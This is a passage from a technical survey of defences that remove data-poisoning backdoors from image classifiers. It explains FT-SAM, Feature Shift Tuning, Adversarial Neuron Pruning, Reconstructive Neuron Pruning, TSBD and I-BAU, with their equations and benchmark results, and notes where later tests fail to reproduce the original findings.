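With 5% of the training data, the method reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. This result is surprising because the teacher is itself an ordinary fine-tuned network, and such networks still had an average ASR of 37.36%. Li and colleagues also chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

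Other teams could not match these results. Zhu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 23.69% over ten attacks, slightly worse than Fine-Pruning's 21.72%. When Zeng and colleagues tested the method on GTSRB, the ASR fell below 20%, but clean accuracy dropped to between 10% and 48%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the method's standard data augmentation, which randomly flips images and so may change the meaning of a traffic sign.

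### FT-SAM: fine-tuning from a worse position

Liu and colleagues had suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, to push the network away from a solution that contains the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, instead finds a small change to the weights before each update that raises the clean loss as much as possible. It computes the gradient at these worse weights and applies the resulting update to the original ones. The gradient is no longer close to zero because the loss is higher at the changed weights. This procedure is called sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique that favours "flat" minima, where small changes to the weights do little harm.

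With $\theta$ for the weights and $\epsilon$ for the change, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the clean set and $T_\theta$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. Dividing by $T_\theta$ measures each change relative to the size of its weight, so large weights may move further. The method approximates the inner solution in one step,

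$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_\theta^2\,\nabla L(\theta)}{\|T_\theta\,\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}.$$

For example, if weights of 0.1 and 1 have equal gradients, the second changes 100 times as much. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because the neurons that responded most to the trigger also tended to have the largest weights. After FT-SAM, the weights were smaller overall, and the neurons with the largest weights had changed the most.

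On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR over ten attacks from 95.71% to 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10%. With only 500 clean images, the ASR stayed below 5% for every attack. But the method depends on a correlation between large weights and the backdoor, and an attacker who controls training might be able to break it by keeping the weights small.

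### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues wanted to separate the tangled features they had found at low poison rates. They first tried replacing the final layer's weights with random ones, freezing that layer, and training the rest of the network. This reduced the average ASR to 15.11%, but clean accuracy fell by almost three points. When they also trained the new final layer, accuracy recovered but the ASR was 52.60%.

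Feature Shift Tuning (FST) also starts from a random final layer and trains the whole network, but it penalises any return to the old final layer. If $w$ holds the new layer's weights, $w^{\text{ori}}$ the original ones and $\theta$ the weights of all earlier layers, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ L(\theta,w)+\alpha\,\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2=\|w^{\text{ori}}\|_2 .$$

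The inner product $\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is large when the two sets of weights point in the same direction. The method rescales $w$ to a fixed length after each update, so the penalty can only turn $w$ away from its old direction. The earlier layers must then produce different features to keep clean images correctly classified. The defender has no triggered images to measure the backdoor's features with, so the method uses the old final layer as a stand-in for those features.

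Min and colleagues tested FST on CIFAR-10 in 19 settings with poison rates of 5% or less. With 2% of the training data and ten epochs of tuning, it reduced the average ASR from 87.81% to 0.52%, while accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. One of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend, deliberately mixes the features of triggered and clean images, but FST reduced its ASR from 83.03% to 1.37%. FT-SAM's average ASR was 22.09% in the same comparison, though Min and colleagues used a simplified version.

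### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These methods have since done less well in tests by other teams. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on networks with a 10% poison rate, using 5% of the training data as the clean set. Each cell gives the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10, then on GTSRB. LIRA is an attack with imperceptible triggers.

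| Attack | Fine-Pruning | FT-SAM | FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 100% | 2.8% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Trojan | 2.1% / 100% | 2.1% / 43.5% | 80.3% / 95.4% |
| Blend | 14.0% / 97.8% | 4.5% / 60.8% | 36.2% / 17.7% |
| WaNet | 0.8% / 10.8% | 1.3% / 0.0% | 2.2% / 0.0% |
| Input-aware | 0.3% / 75.6% | 1.0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.0% |
| LIRA | 0.2% / 8.0% | 0.5% / 0.0% | 19.9% / 0.0% |
| Average | 19.6% / 65.4% | 2.0% / 34.1% | 39.9% / 35.5% |

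BadNets, the simplest attack, was the hardest to remove, and the elaborate WaNet was among the easiest. FST's failure on BadNets contradicts the results of Min and colleagues, who had used it to reduce the ASR to 0.02% or less on both datasets. The higher poison rate is unlikely to explain this, because high rates made backdoors easier to remove by tuning in their experiments. Iwahana and colleagues were comparing these methods with one of their own and may not have found the best settings for each, but a defender who cannot measure the ASR would also have difficulty finding them.

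Song, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* by using the ASR to choose the settings. They saved several versions of each repaired network and kept the most accurate one with an ASR of at most 10%. Under these generous conditions, Fine-Pruning met the limit for BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack on all three datasets. Plain fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation never met it for the input-aware attack.

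Song and colleagues also found that average accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Fine-Pruning removed a BadNets backdoor and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.55 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 16 points.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies networks that locate objects as well as name them. It compares fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and FT-SAM with a method that trains on adversarial examples. The adversarial method reduced the ASR more than the other three, with a modest drop in clean performance.

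Gains in clean accuracy after a repair can also be misleading, because the network may have been undertrained. *TARE* (2026) applies the same defences to "twin" networks that never had a backdoor. Fine-tuning at the default learning rate raised the accuracy of one undertrained twin from 82.83% to 88.93%, but left another, which started at 91.44%, essentially unchanged. Undertraining may also explain why one clean-label network in Zhu and colleagues' tests improved from 84.55% to 90.72% with FT-SAM, since plain fine-tuning raised it to 90.38%.

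## Adversarial Neuron Pruning: finding sensitive neurons without a trigger

Fine-Pruning often removes the wrong neurons because it selects them only by how active they are on clean images. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, rank neurons by how much damage a small change to them can do. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), removes the most sensitive neurons and leaves all other weights unchanged.

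### Activating the backdoor from inside

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. Wu and Wang scale all the weights $w_k$ of neuron $k$ by one factor and its bias $b_k$ by another. If $h$ holds the outputs of the previous layer, the neuron's own output becomes

$$h_k=\sigma\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k^{\top}h+(1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big).$$

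They then search for the factors that do the most harm on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons, $L$ is the loss on the clean set and $\epsilon$ limits each change. With $\epsilon=0.4$, every factor lies between 0.6 and 1.4.

Wu and Wang ran this search on a clean CIFAR-10 network, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. For the same $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although none of these images carried a trigger.

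Wu and Wang suggest that the perturbation activates neurons that normally respond only to the trigger. Suppose a neuron outputs its weighted sum plus its bias, or 0 if the result is negative. On a clean image the weighted sum is 3 and the bias is −3.5, so the neuron outputs 0. If the search multiplies the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6, the neuron outputs 4.2 − 2.1 = 2.1 without the trigger.

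The backdoored network's sensitivity could also have come from class imbalance. The BadNets attack had moved 5% of the images from every other class into the target class, leaving 7,250 training images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others. To test this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data with correct labels. It was about as hard to disrupt as the ordinary clean network, so the imbalance does not explain the sensitivity.

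### Learning which neurons to remove

ANP multiplies each neuron's weights by a mask value $m_k$, where 1 keeps the neuron and 0 prunes it. In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" is a whole filter, a set of weights that scans the image and produces one map of activations, called a channel. The ResNet-18 network in these experiments has 4,810 neurons but about 11 million weights. Wu and Wang argue that a small clean set is enough because there are so few masks to learn.

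Trying every combination of kept and pruned neurons is impossible, so ANP lets each mask take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts it by gradient descent. The objective is

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images. The second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The perturbation is added to the mask, so with $\epsilon=0.4$ it can raise a neuron's weights to 1.4 times their original size if the mask is 1, but only to 0.4 times if the mask is 0. Lowering a sensitive neuron's mask therefore limits the harm the perturbation can cause. The first term penalizes lowering the masks of neurons needed to classify clean images.

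All masks start at 1. In each round, ANP draws random perturbations, moves each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any that exceed the limit. It then updates the masks. After 2,000 rounds, it sets masks below 0.2 to 0 and all others to 1. The remaining neurons keep their original weights, and ANP does no fine-tuning afterwards. Two years later, FT-SAM used a similar perturbation to retrain the whole network.

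ANP is thus a min-max problem over weights. Its inner search looks for one change to the network, rather than one change to the images as in Zeng and colleagues' method, and it never reconstructs an input pattern. The defender doesn't have to assume that the trigger is small or fixed, or run a separate search for each class. But a low final loss does not directly limit what any input pattern can do. The repair depends on the observed link between sensitivity and the backdoor, which is loose, since clean networks have some sensitive neurons too.

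### Batch normalisation

Most modern image networks contain a step that would cancel ANP's perturbation. Batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard range, which makes training more stable. If $z$ is the channel's value before this step, the output is

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{s}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $z$ over the current batch of images. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are trained parameters.

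Suppose ANP multiplies a filter's weights and bias by 1.4. Then $z$, $\mu$ and $s$ all grow by the same factor, so the output stays the same. Changing only the bias has no effect either, because subtracting the mean cancels the change.

Wu and Wang therefore perturb $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which act after the normalisation, and apply the mask to $\gamma$. Pruning a channel sets its $\gamma$ to 0 and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, so the channel outputs the same values for every image, with or without the trigger.

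### The original results

The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images (1% of the training set) and the same settings for every attack ($\epsilon=0.4$, $\alpha=0.2$). SIG is a clean-label attack that overlays a pattern of stripes. The ASR here excludes target-class images, so a perfect repair scores close to 0%.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR after Fine-Pruning | ASR after ANP | Clean accuracy, before → after ANP |
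|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% | 93.73% → 90.20% |
| Blend | 100% | 65.39% | 0.46% | 94.82% → 93.44% |
| Input-aware, one target | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% | 93.89% → 92.62% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% | 94.10% → 92.79% |
| Clean-label patch | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% | 93.78% → 92.67% |
| SIG | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% | 93.64% → 93.40% |

Fine-tuning at a high learning rate weakened the backdoors almost as much as ANP did, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.04 points on average, compared with 1.47 for ANP. ANP took about four minutes per network.

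With 5,000 clean images, Fine-Pruning also brought every ASR below 7%, but it lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points. ANP's advantage was clearest with little data. With only 50 images, its average ASR was at most 5.70% for every attack, though accuracy fell to between 86% and 90%. Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning barely weakened the Blend attack with the same number of images. Chai and Chen later found that ANP failed with ten images and on small networks.

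Wu and Wang also trained the masks without any perturbation. No mask came close to 0. Pruning the 5% of neurons with the lowest mask values still removed the backdoor, but it also damaged clean accuracy. The perturbation is therefore needed to separate the backdoor's neurons from the useful ones.

A more thorough inner search can improve the repair or make it worse, depending on the perturbation size $\epsilon$. For Blend with $\epsilon=0.1$, using ten gradient steps per round instead of one reduced the ASR from 65.19% to 0.90%. With $\epsilon=0.4$, the same change raised it from 0.46% to 31.34%, even though ANP pruned more neurons (296 instead of 233). Wu and Wang think that a strong perturbation makes too many ordinary neurons look suspicious. If so, optimizing ANP's objective more thoroughly may make the backdoor neurons harder to identify.

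Wu and Wang recommend tuning the settings on a known attack such as BadNets and reusing them, because $\alpha$ had similar effects across the three attacks they compared. But the settings did not work for every network design. On MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, training the masks failed at $\epsilon=0.4$, so they had to lower $\epsilon$ to 0.2.

### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023), by several of the researchers who developed Neural Attention Distillation, proposes another way to find the backdoor neurons. The method first trains the network to raise its loss on the clean set until its accuracy there falls to chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10. This "clean unlearning" removes the network's ability to do its ordinary task, whereas unlearning in Neural Cleanse removes the backdoor. The damaged network tends to assign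 all clean images to the attacker's target class, so this step also reveals the target.

The second step freezes the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and learns a mask with one value per filter:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n} L(m\odot\hat\theta).$$

Finally, the defender returns to the original network and prunes the filters whose masks have fallen the most.

Recovery can't simply reverse the damage, because unlearning can change every weight separately while the mask can only shrink whole filters. Li and colleagues believe that recovery reuses the backdoor's filters to make up for the lost clean features, which lowers those filters' mask values. A simpler explanation is that these filters are pushing clean images towards the target class, so shrinking them is an easy way to reduce the errors.

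The unlearning and recovery steps are both necessary. On a BadNets network, learning the mask without unlearning first left the ASR at 100%. Pruning after unlearning, without the recovery step, removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy to 40.5%.

With 500 clean images, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) reduced the average ASR over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.34% to 5.03%, while accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. In the same test, ANP left an average ASR of 14.25% and an accuracy of 90.64%. Most of the difference in ASR came from a few attacks. For FC, which optimises the poisoned images so that their features collide with clean ones, the ASR was 74.75% after ANP and 1.80% after RNP.

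RNP is sensitive to the pruning threshold. On the BadNets network, a threshold of 0.65 removed 23 filters and left the ASR at 81%, while 0.7 removed 41 filters and reduced the ASR to 0.2%. A threshold of 0.8 removed 178 filters, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 86.92%. As in Fine-Pruning, the defender stops pruning once accuracy has dropped by a set amount, here about two points.

Low poison rates were difficult for both methods. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data with BadNets, RNP left an ASR of 5.29% and an accuracy of 84.8%, while ANP left an ASR of 75.8% and an accuracy of 59.42%. With 250 poisoned images, or 0.5%, both methods reduced the ASR to 0%, but this means little because accuracy was only 56.32% after RNP and 14.42% after ANP. Li and colleagues think that the backdoor's neurons are harder to separate from the clean ones when there are few poisoned examples, much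 as Min and colleagues found for features.

### Pruning by weight change

Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), compared how clean unlearning and "poison unlearning" change each neuron's weights. Poison unlearning raises the loss on triggered images labelled with the target class, so it requires the trigger, which researchers have but a defender may not. The neurons whose weights changed most under clean unlearning also tended to change most under poison unlearning.

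They measure the change in neuron $k$ by adding up the absolute changes in its weights,

$$\mathrm{NWC}_k=\sum_i\big|\hat\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,i}\big|,$$

where $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ are the weights before and after clean unlearning. A high value marks a neuron as suspicious.

This conflicts with the explanation for RNP. Li and colleagues say that clean unlearning mainly changes the clean neurons and barely changes the backdoor's neurons, but Lin and colleagues find that the backdoor's neurons change the most. The evidence favours Lin and colleagues. They compared several rankings of neurons with the neurons that the real trigger affected most, and their ranking matched better than those of Fine-Pruning, ANP and RNP. They also found that clean unlearning made the neurons more active on triggered images, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the damaged network favours the target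 class. But Lin and colleagues' plots come from the last convolutional layer, and earlier layers may behave differently.

The full method, Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), selects the 15% of neurons with the largest changes. Of all the weights in these neurons, it zeroes the 70% that changed most, working in the original network. This spares some weights that also help classify clean images. The defender then fine-tunes the network on the clean set with a penalty on the size of the gradient. In practice, each update mixes the ordinary gradient with one computed at weights shifted slightly to increase the loss, much as in FT-SAM.

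For four attacks on CIFAR-10, zeroing the weights reduced the ASR to 0% but also lowered accuracy to 81–83%. Ordinary fine-tuning restored the accuracy but raised the ASR to as much as 7.6%. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty kept the ASR below 3%. Li and colleagues had also seen the ASR rise, from 0.20% to 3.78%, when they fine-tuned a BadNets network after RNP. Fine-tuning on clean images alone can therefore partly restore a backdoor after pruning. Later researchers tested repaired networks more harshly by retraining them on images containing the trigger.

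Using 5% of the training data, TSBD reduced the average ASR over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.29% to 2.18%. It also reduced ASR to 0.93% on GTSRB and 1.01% on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 2.4 points. It was less effective at a 1% poison rate.

Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.34% to 91.70%, but *TARE* traces this gain to undertrained networks. Training normally lowers the learning rate towards the end, but BackdoorBench's recipe for WaNet never does. TSBD raised the accuracy of never-poisoned networks trained this way by 1.11 points, but lowered it by 2.59 points in networks trained with a falling learning rate.

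### What later tests found

Other teams have not reproduced the original results consistently. When Lin and colleagues tested ANP on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 36.53% on the PreAct-ResNet18 network and 0.93% on VGG19-BN. RNP left an ASR of 29.28% on PreAct-ResNet18. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the ASR to 0.02%, but accuracy dropped from 56.22% to 32.24%.

Iwahana and colleagues ran the same tests on all three methods and on Fine-Pruning, FT-SAM and FST. Each cell gives the average remaining ASR, then clean accuracy.

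| Dataset and network | Accuracy, no defence | ANP | RNP | TSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 49.3% / 89.9% | 62.7% / 93.6% | 47.4% / 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 25.0% / 33.8% | 41.0% / 57.6% | 27.5% / 81.3% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.2% | 59.4% / 84.2% | 14.5% / 87.6% | 75.0% / 93.2% |

The averages combine results that were nearly all-or-nothing. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ANP reduced the ASR below 3% for BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack but left it above 90% for the other three attacks. It also had no effect on the BadNets backdoor in the GTSRB network. TSBD's worst result was for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where it left an ASR of 91.4% and an accuracy of 29.2%.

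The choice of pruning threshold probably explains part of the disagreement. *TARE* reports that BackdoorBench sets ANP's threshold using the ASR on the test set, which no real defender can do. In a separate experiment with 14 BadNets networks, *TARE* set the threshold by clean accuracy alone, allowing a drop of two points. ANP then brought the ASR below 5% in only three of the 14, and the average ASR was 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons worked in five of eight networks but destroyed two others.

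## I-BAU: trigger search and weight repair as one min-max problem

Neural Cleanse searches for triggers only once, before it repairs the network. Zeng and colleagues' Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU) repeats the search after every change to the weights. It also estimates how the worst perturbation will shift as the weights change.

### One search for all classes

I-BAU solves the min-max problem $\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}H(\delta,\theta)$, where $H(\delta,\theta)$ is the average loss of the network with weights $\theta$ when the same perturbation $\delta$ is added to every clean image.

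Neural Cleanse's search for a patch is a form of the inner maximisation, and its unlearning a form of the outer minimisation. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR as special cases that solve the two halves separately. The match is loose, because Neural Cleanse replaces pixels through a mask and keeps that mask as small as possible, while I-BAU adds the same numbers to every image and only limits their size.

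I-BAU searches for a trigger that raises the loss on the correct label. A working trigger does this whichever class the attacker chose, so a single search replaces the separate searches Neural Cleanse runs for each class, and the defender doesn't need an outlier test.

I-BAU's search can also find the triggers used in all-to-all attacks, which Neural Cleanse misses. In these attacks, the patch sends each class to a different label, but it raises the loss on images of every class, which is the effect I-BAU searches for.

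The objective has no separate term for clean accuracy and doesn't need one, because the search includes $\delta=0$ and the worst loss is therefore never lower than the loss on unaltered images. But the search may also find a universal perturbation unrelated to the backdoor, since clean networks have universal perturbations too. Training against such a perturbation can reduce accuracy without making the network safer.

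### Why simple alternation is unstable

An obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate, as in adversarial training, between finding the worst perturbation and training the network on the perturbed images. Zeng and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, using Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm for the search. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly and erratically within each run and varied widely across the 20 runs.

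They attribute part of this to the search algorithm, which builds a universal perturbation by adding up perturbations for individual images. These can cancel each other out.

They also question the gradient that alternation uses. Let $\phi(\theta)=\max_\delta H(\delta,\theta)$ be the worst loss for given weights. The worst perturbation $\delta^*$ depends on the weights, but alternation treats it as fixed while it updates them. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, which gives

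$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H(\delta^*,\theta).$$

Because $\delta^*$ maximizes the loss, a small shift in $\delta^*$ barely changes the loss, just as a small sideways step at the top of a hill barely changes your height. The gradient therefore doesn't need a term for the shift.

The appendix to *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) gives conditions for this formula. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact, as it is under any closed norm bound. The loss must be differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that is continuous in both the weights and the perturbation. The formula then holds if exactly one perturbation reaches the maximum. If several do, $\phi$ may not be differentiable at that point.

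In practice, the search stops after a limited number of steps, usually short of the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply in that case, although adversarial training still works well. Mądry and colleagues partly defend the approach by arguing that if the search finds the worst perturbation within some smaller region, the update still lowers the worst loss there. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the search ends far from any maximum.

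Zeng and colleagues also write that Danskin's theorem holds only for convex losses. The version above does not require convexity, so the inexact search is the more convincing explanation.

### Deriving the implicit hypergradient

Let $\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation that the search actually finds, whether or not it is the worst one. The loss to minimise is then $\psi(\theta)=H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$. The weights affect $\psi$ both directly and through the perturbation, so the chain rule gives

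$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H+\big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\nabla_\delta H.$$

The first term is the direct gradient, which alternation already uses. The second is the indirect gradient, which combines $\nabla_\delta H$, the effect of the perturbation on the loss, with $\nabla\delta(\theta)$, the effect of each weight on each value in the perturbation. The whole expression is called a hypergradient.

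The difficult part is $\nabla\delta(\theta)$, because $\delta(\theta)$ comes from a search and has no formula to differentiate. Suppose, though, that the search has reached a point where the loss is flat in every direction, so that $\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=0$. If this is to stay true as the weights change, the derivative of the left side with respect to $\theta$ must also be zero:

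$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\;\nabla\delta(\theta)+\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H=0,$$

$$\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H.$$

This step uses the implicit function theorem, and it requires the matrix $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$, the Hessian, to have an inverse.

If the loss is exactly flat, $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, so the indirect gradient vanishes and the hypergradient equals the ordinary gradient. The indirect gradient therefore matters only when the search has stopped early, but then the formula for $\nabla\delta(\theta)$ is no longer exact. Zeng and colleagues use it as an approximation, arguing that optimisation methods based on second derivatives usually tolerate errors in the Hessian.

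A small example shows why this can still help. Take $H(\delta,\theta)=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, with a single weight $\theta=2$. The maximum is at $\delta=\theta=2$, so the worst loss is $\theta^2/2$ and its gradient is $\theta=2$. If the search stops halfway, at $\delta=1$, the direct gradient is $\delta=1$, so alternation gets only half the correct gradient. At that point $\nabla_\delta H=\theta-\delta=1$ and the formula gives $\nabla\delta(\theta)=1$, so the indirect gradient is also 1, which brings the total to the correct value of 2. The correction is exact here because $H$ is quadratic in $\delta$, but it is only approximate for a neural network.

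For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. I-BAU avoids building this matrix by using an iterative solver to estimate the vector $q$ that satisfies $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\,q=\nabla_\delta H$. Each of the solver's five rounds improves the estimate by multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which standard software can do without storing the matrix. The calculation also uses only the final perturbation, so I-BAU doesn't have to keep every step of the search in memory.

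### The algorithm

I-BAU starts from the backdoored weights. In each round, it

1. sets $\delta$ to zero;
2. takes several gradient steps that raise $H$, while keeping $\delta$ within the limit $C$;
3. computes the direct gradient and uses the solver to estimate the indirect one;
4. adds the two and moves the weights one step in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the main experiments, the limit $C$ on the trigger's L2 norm was 10, which is generous for a 32 × 32 image because it allows every colour value to change by 0.18 at once. On GTSRB, Zeng and colleagues also tried limits of 0.5, 5 and 20, and no limit beyond keeping the trigger's values between 0 and 1. The trigger in that test, Trojan Watermark, had an L2 norm of 8.7. I-BAU removed the backdoor at every limit above 8.7, and the larger limits did little extra harm to clean accuracy. A high limit is therefore the better choice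 when the defender does not know the trigger's size.

The learning rate is harder to choose. Zeng and colleagues used 0.1 in most experiments but 0.0001 for a larger network with a WaNet backdoor. The CIFAR-10 example in their published code, *I-BAU*, uses 0.001 and three rounds. They also report that the same experiments needed more rounds on two other graphics card models, which suggests that the method is sensitive to small numerical differences.

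### What the theorems assume

Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated hypergradient. If $\nabla\tilde\psi$ is the estimate after $t$ steps, then

$$\big\|\nabla\tilde\psi-\nabla\psi\big\|\le\Big(c_1+c_2\,\frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\Big)\rho(t)+c_3\,q^t.$$

Here $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants for the current weights, $q$ is now a number below 1, and $\rho(t)$ measures how far the search is from its end point. Both $\rho(t)$ and $q^t$ shrink towards zero as $t$ grows, so the estimate approaches the exact value.

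The proof assumes that the first and second derivatives of the loss change smoothly, and that the loss is "strongly convex" in the perturbation, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. This looks like a slip, because the inner step maximises the loss, and gradient ascent is sure to reach a single peak if the loss is strongly concave, like a dome. The loss of a deep network is neither convex nor concave, so it can have many peaks, and the search may end on a different one each time. The theorem therefore does not cover the networks in the experiments. Even where it holds, it limits the error in one gradient and does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears.

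Two more theorems bound how often any trigger within the limit could fool the repaired network on images outside the clean set, provided the clean images are a random sample from the same source. One covers linear classifiers and the other covers neural networks. Both bounds start from the error on the clean set and add terms that shrink as the number of clean images $n$ grows.

One of these terms is $3\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of images and $\xi$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With $\xi=0.05$, it adds about 5 percentage points for 5,000 images and about 37 points for 100 images. For neural networks, another term multiplies together how much each layer can stretch its input, which can make the whole bound too large to be useful.

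The measured gaps were much smaller. On a ResNet-18 backdoored with the Trojan Watermark trigger, the error on the clean set and the error on new images differed by an average of 1.67 points with 500 clean images and 0.35 points with 5,000.

### Results with one trigger

The main tests used a small VGG network with six convolutional layers and a poison rate of 20%. The defender had 5,000 clean images from the test set, and the results come from the remaining test images. These ASR figures include images that already belong to the target class, so a perfectly repaired model would still have an ASR of about 10% for the single-target attacks on CIFAR-10.

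| Attack (CIFAR-10) | ASR after Neural Cleanse | ASR after DeepInspect | ASR after Neural Attention Distillation | ASR after I-BAU | Clean accuracy, before → after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.76% | 48.50% | 11.66% | 12.30% | 84.94% → 83.35% |
| Blend | 33.96% | 52.62% | 13.02% | 12.96% | 84.82% → 82.30% |
| l0-inv | 8.78% | 29.10% | 7.22% | 9.54% | 85.36% → 84.08% |
| l2-inv | 8.08% | 7.82% | 12.56% | 7.48% | 85.26% → 83.48% |
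| Smooth | 46.88% | 61.82% | 54.38% | 18.30% | 85.34% → 83.46% |
| Trojan Square | 8.02% | 6.94% | 7.84% | 9.82% | 84.76% → 83.18% |
| Trojan Watermark | 6.02% | 7.24% | 0.82% | 3.42% | 84.92% → 83.58% |
| All-to-all | 82.88% | 56.38% | 2.34% | 10.46% | 86.38% → 80.34% |

I-BAU was the only method that worked reasonably well against all eight attacks. Neural Cleanse did about as well on five of them but failed on Blend, Smooth and the all-to-all attack. Neural Attention Distillation failed only on Smooth, but it reduced clean accuracy to between 43% and 79%.

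After I-BAU, the all-to-all attack still had an ASR of 10.46%, which suggests that some of the backdoor survived. In that attack, a network without a backdoor gives the attacker's label only by mistake. With an accuracy of 80.34% and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, its ASR would be about 2%. On GTSRB, I-BAU reduced the ASR of the same attack to 0.04%.

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues stopped I-BAU when its clean accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective alternative defence, and reported its ASR at that point. This makes the comparison fairer, but a defender who runs only I-BAU can't choose a stopping point this way. On GTSRB, they ran a fixed 100 rounds. The ASR was at most 5.11% for all eight attacks, and clean accuracy rose in every case.

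Neural Cleanse did slightly better than I-BAU against Trojan Watermark at lower poison rates. At 5%, it left an ASR of 5.58%, against 9.78% for I-BAU, and at 0.5% the two were almost equal. I-BAU was again the better method when there was little clean data. With 100 clean images, it still removed the backdoor, though accuracy fell to 76.9%.

I-BAU was also much faster against single-target attacks. On average, it took 6.82 seconds to bring the ASR below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 384.92 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes to search, the times were 7.84 and 1,864.96 seconds. One round of I-BAU was usually enough. But these times depend on measuring the ASR to know when to stop, so in practice a defender would probably run more rounds.

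### Several triggers, and triggers that are not fixed patterns

In a harder test, the networks had seven triggers, each with its own target class. Neural Cleanse detected none of them on CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets. I-BAU reduced the average ASR there from 98.37% to 12.96%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. Neural Attention Distillation achieved almost the same result, with an ASR of 10.93% and an accuracy of 77.38%. On GTSRB, I-BAU left an average ASR of 4.18% and raised clean accuracy from 97.18% to 99.09%.

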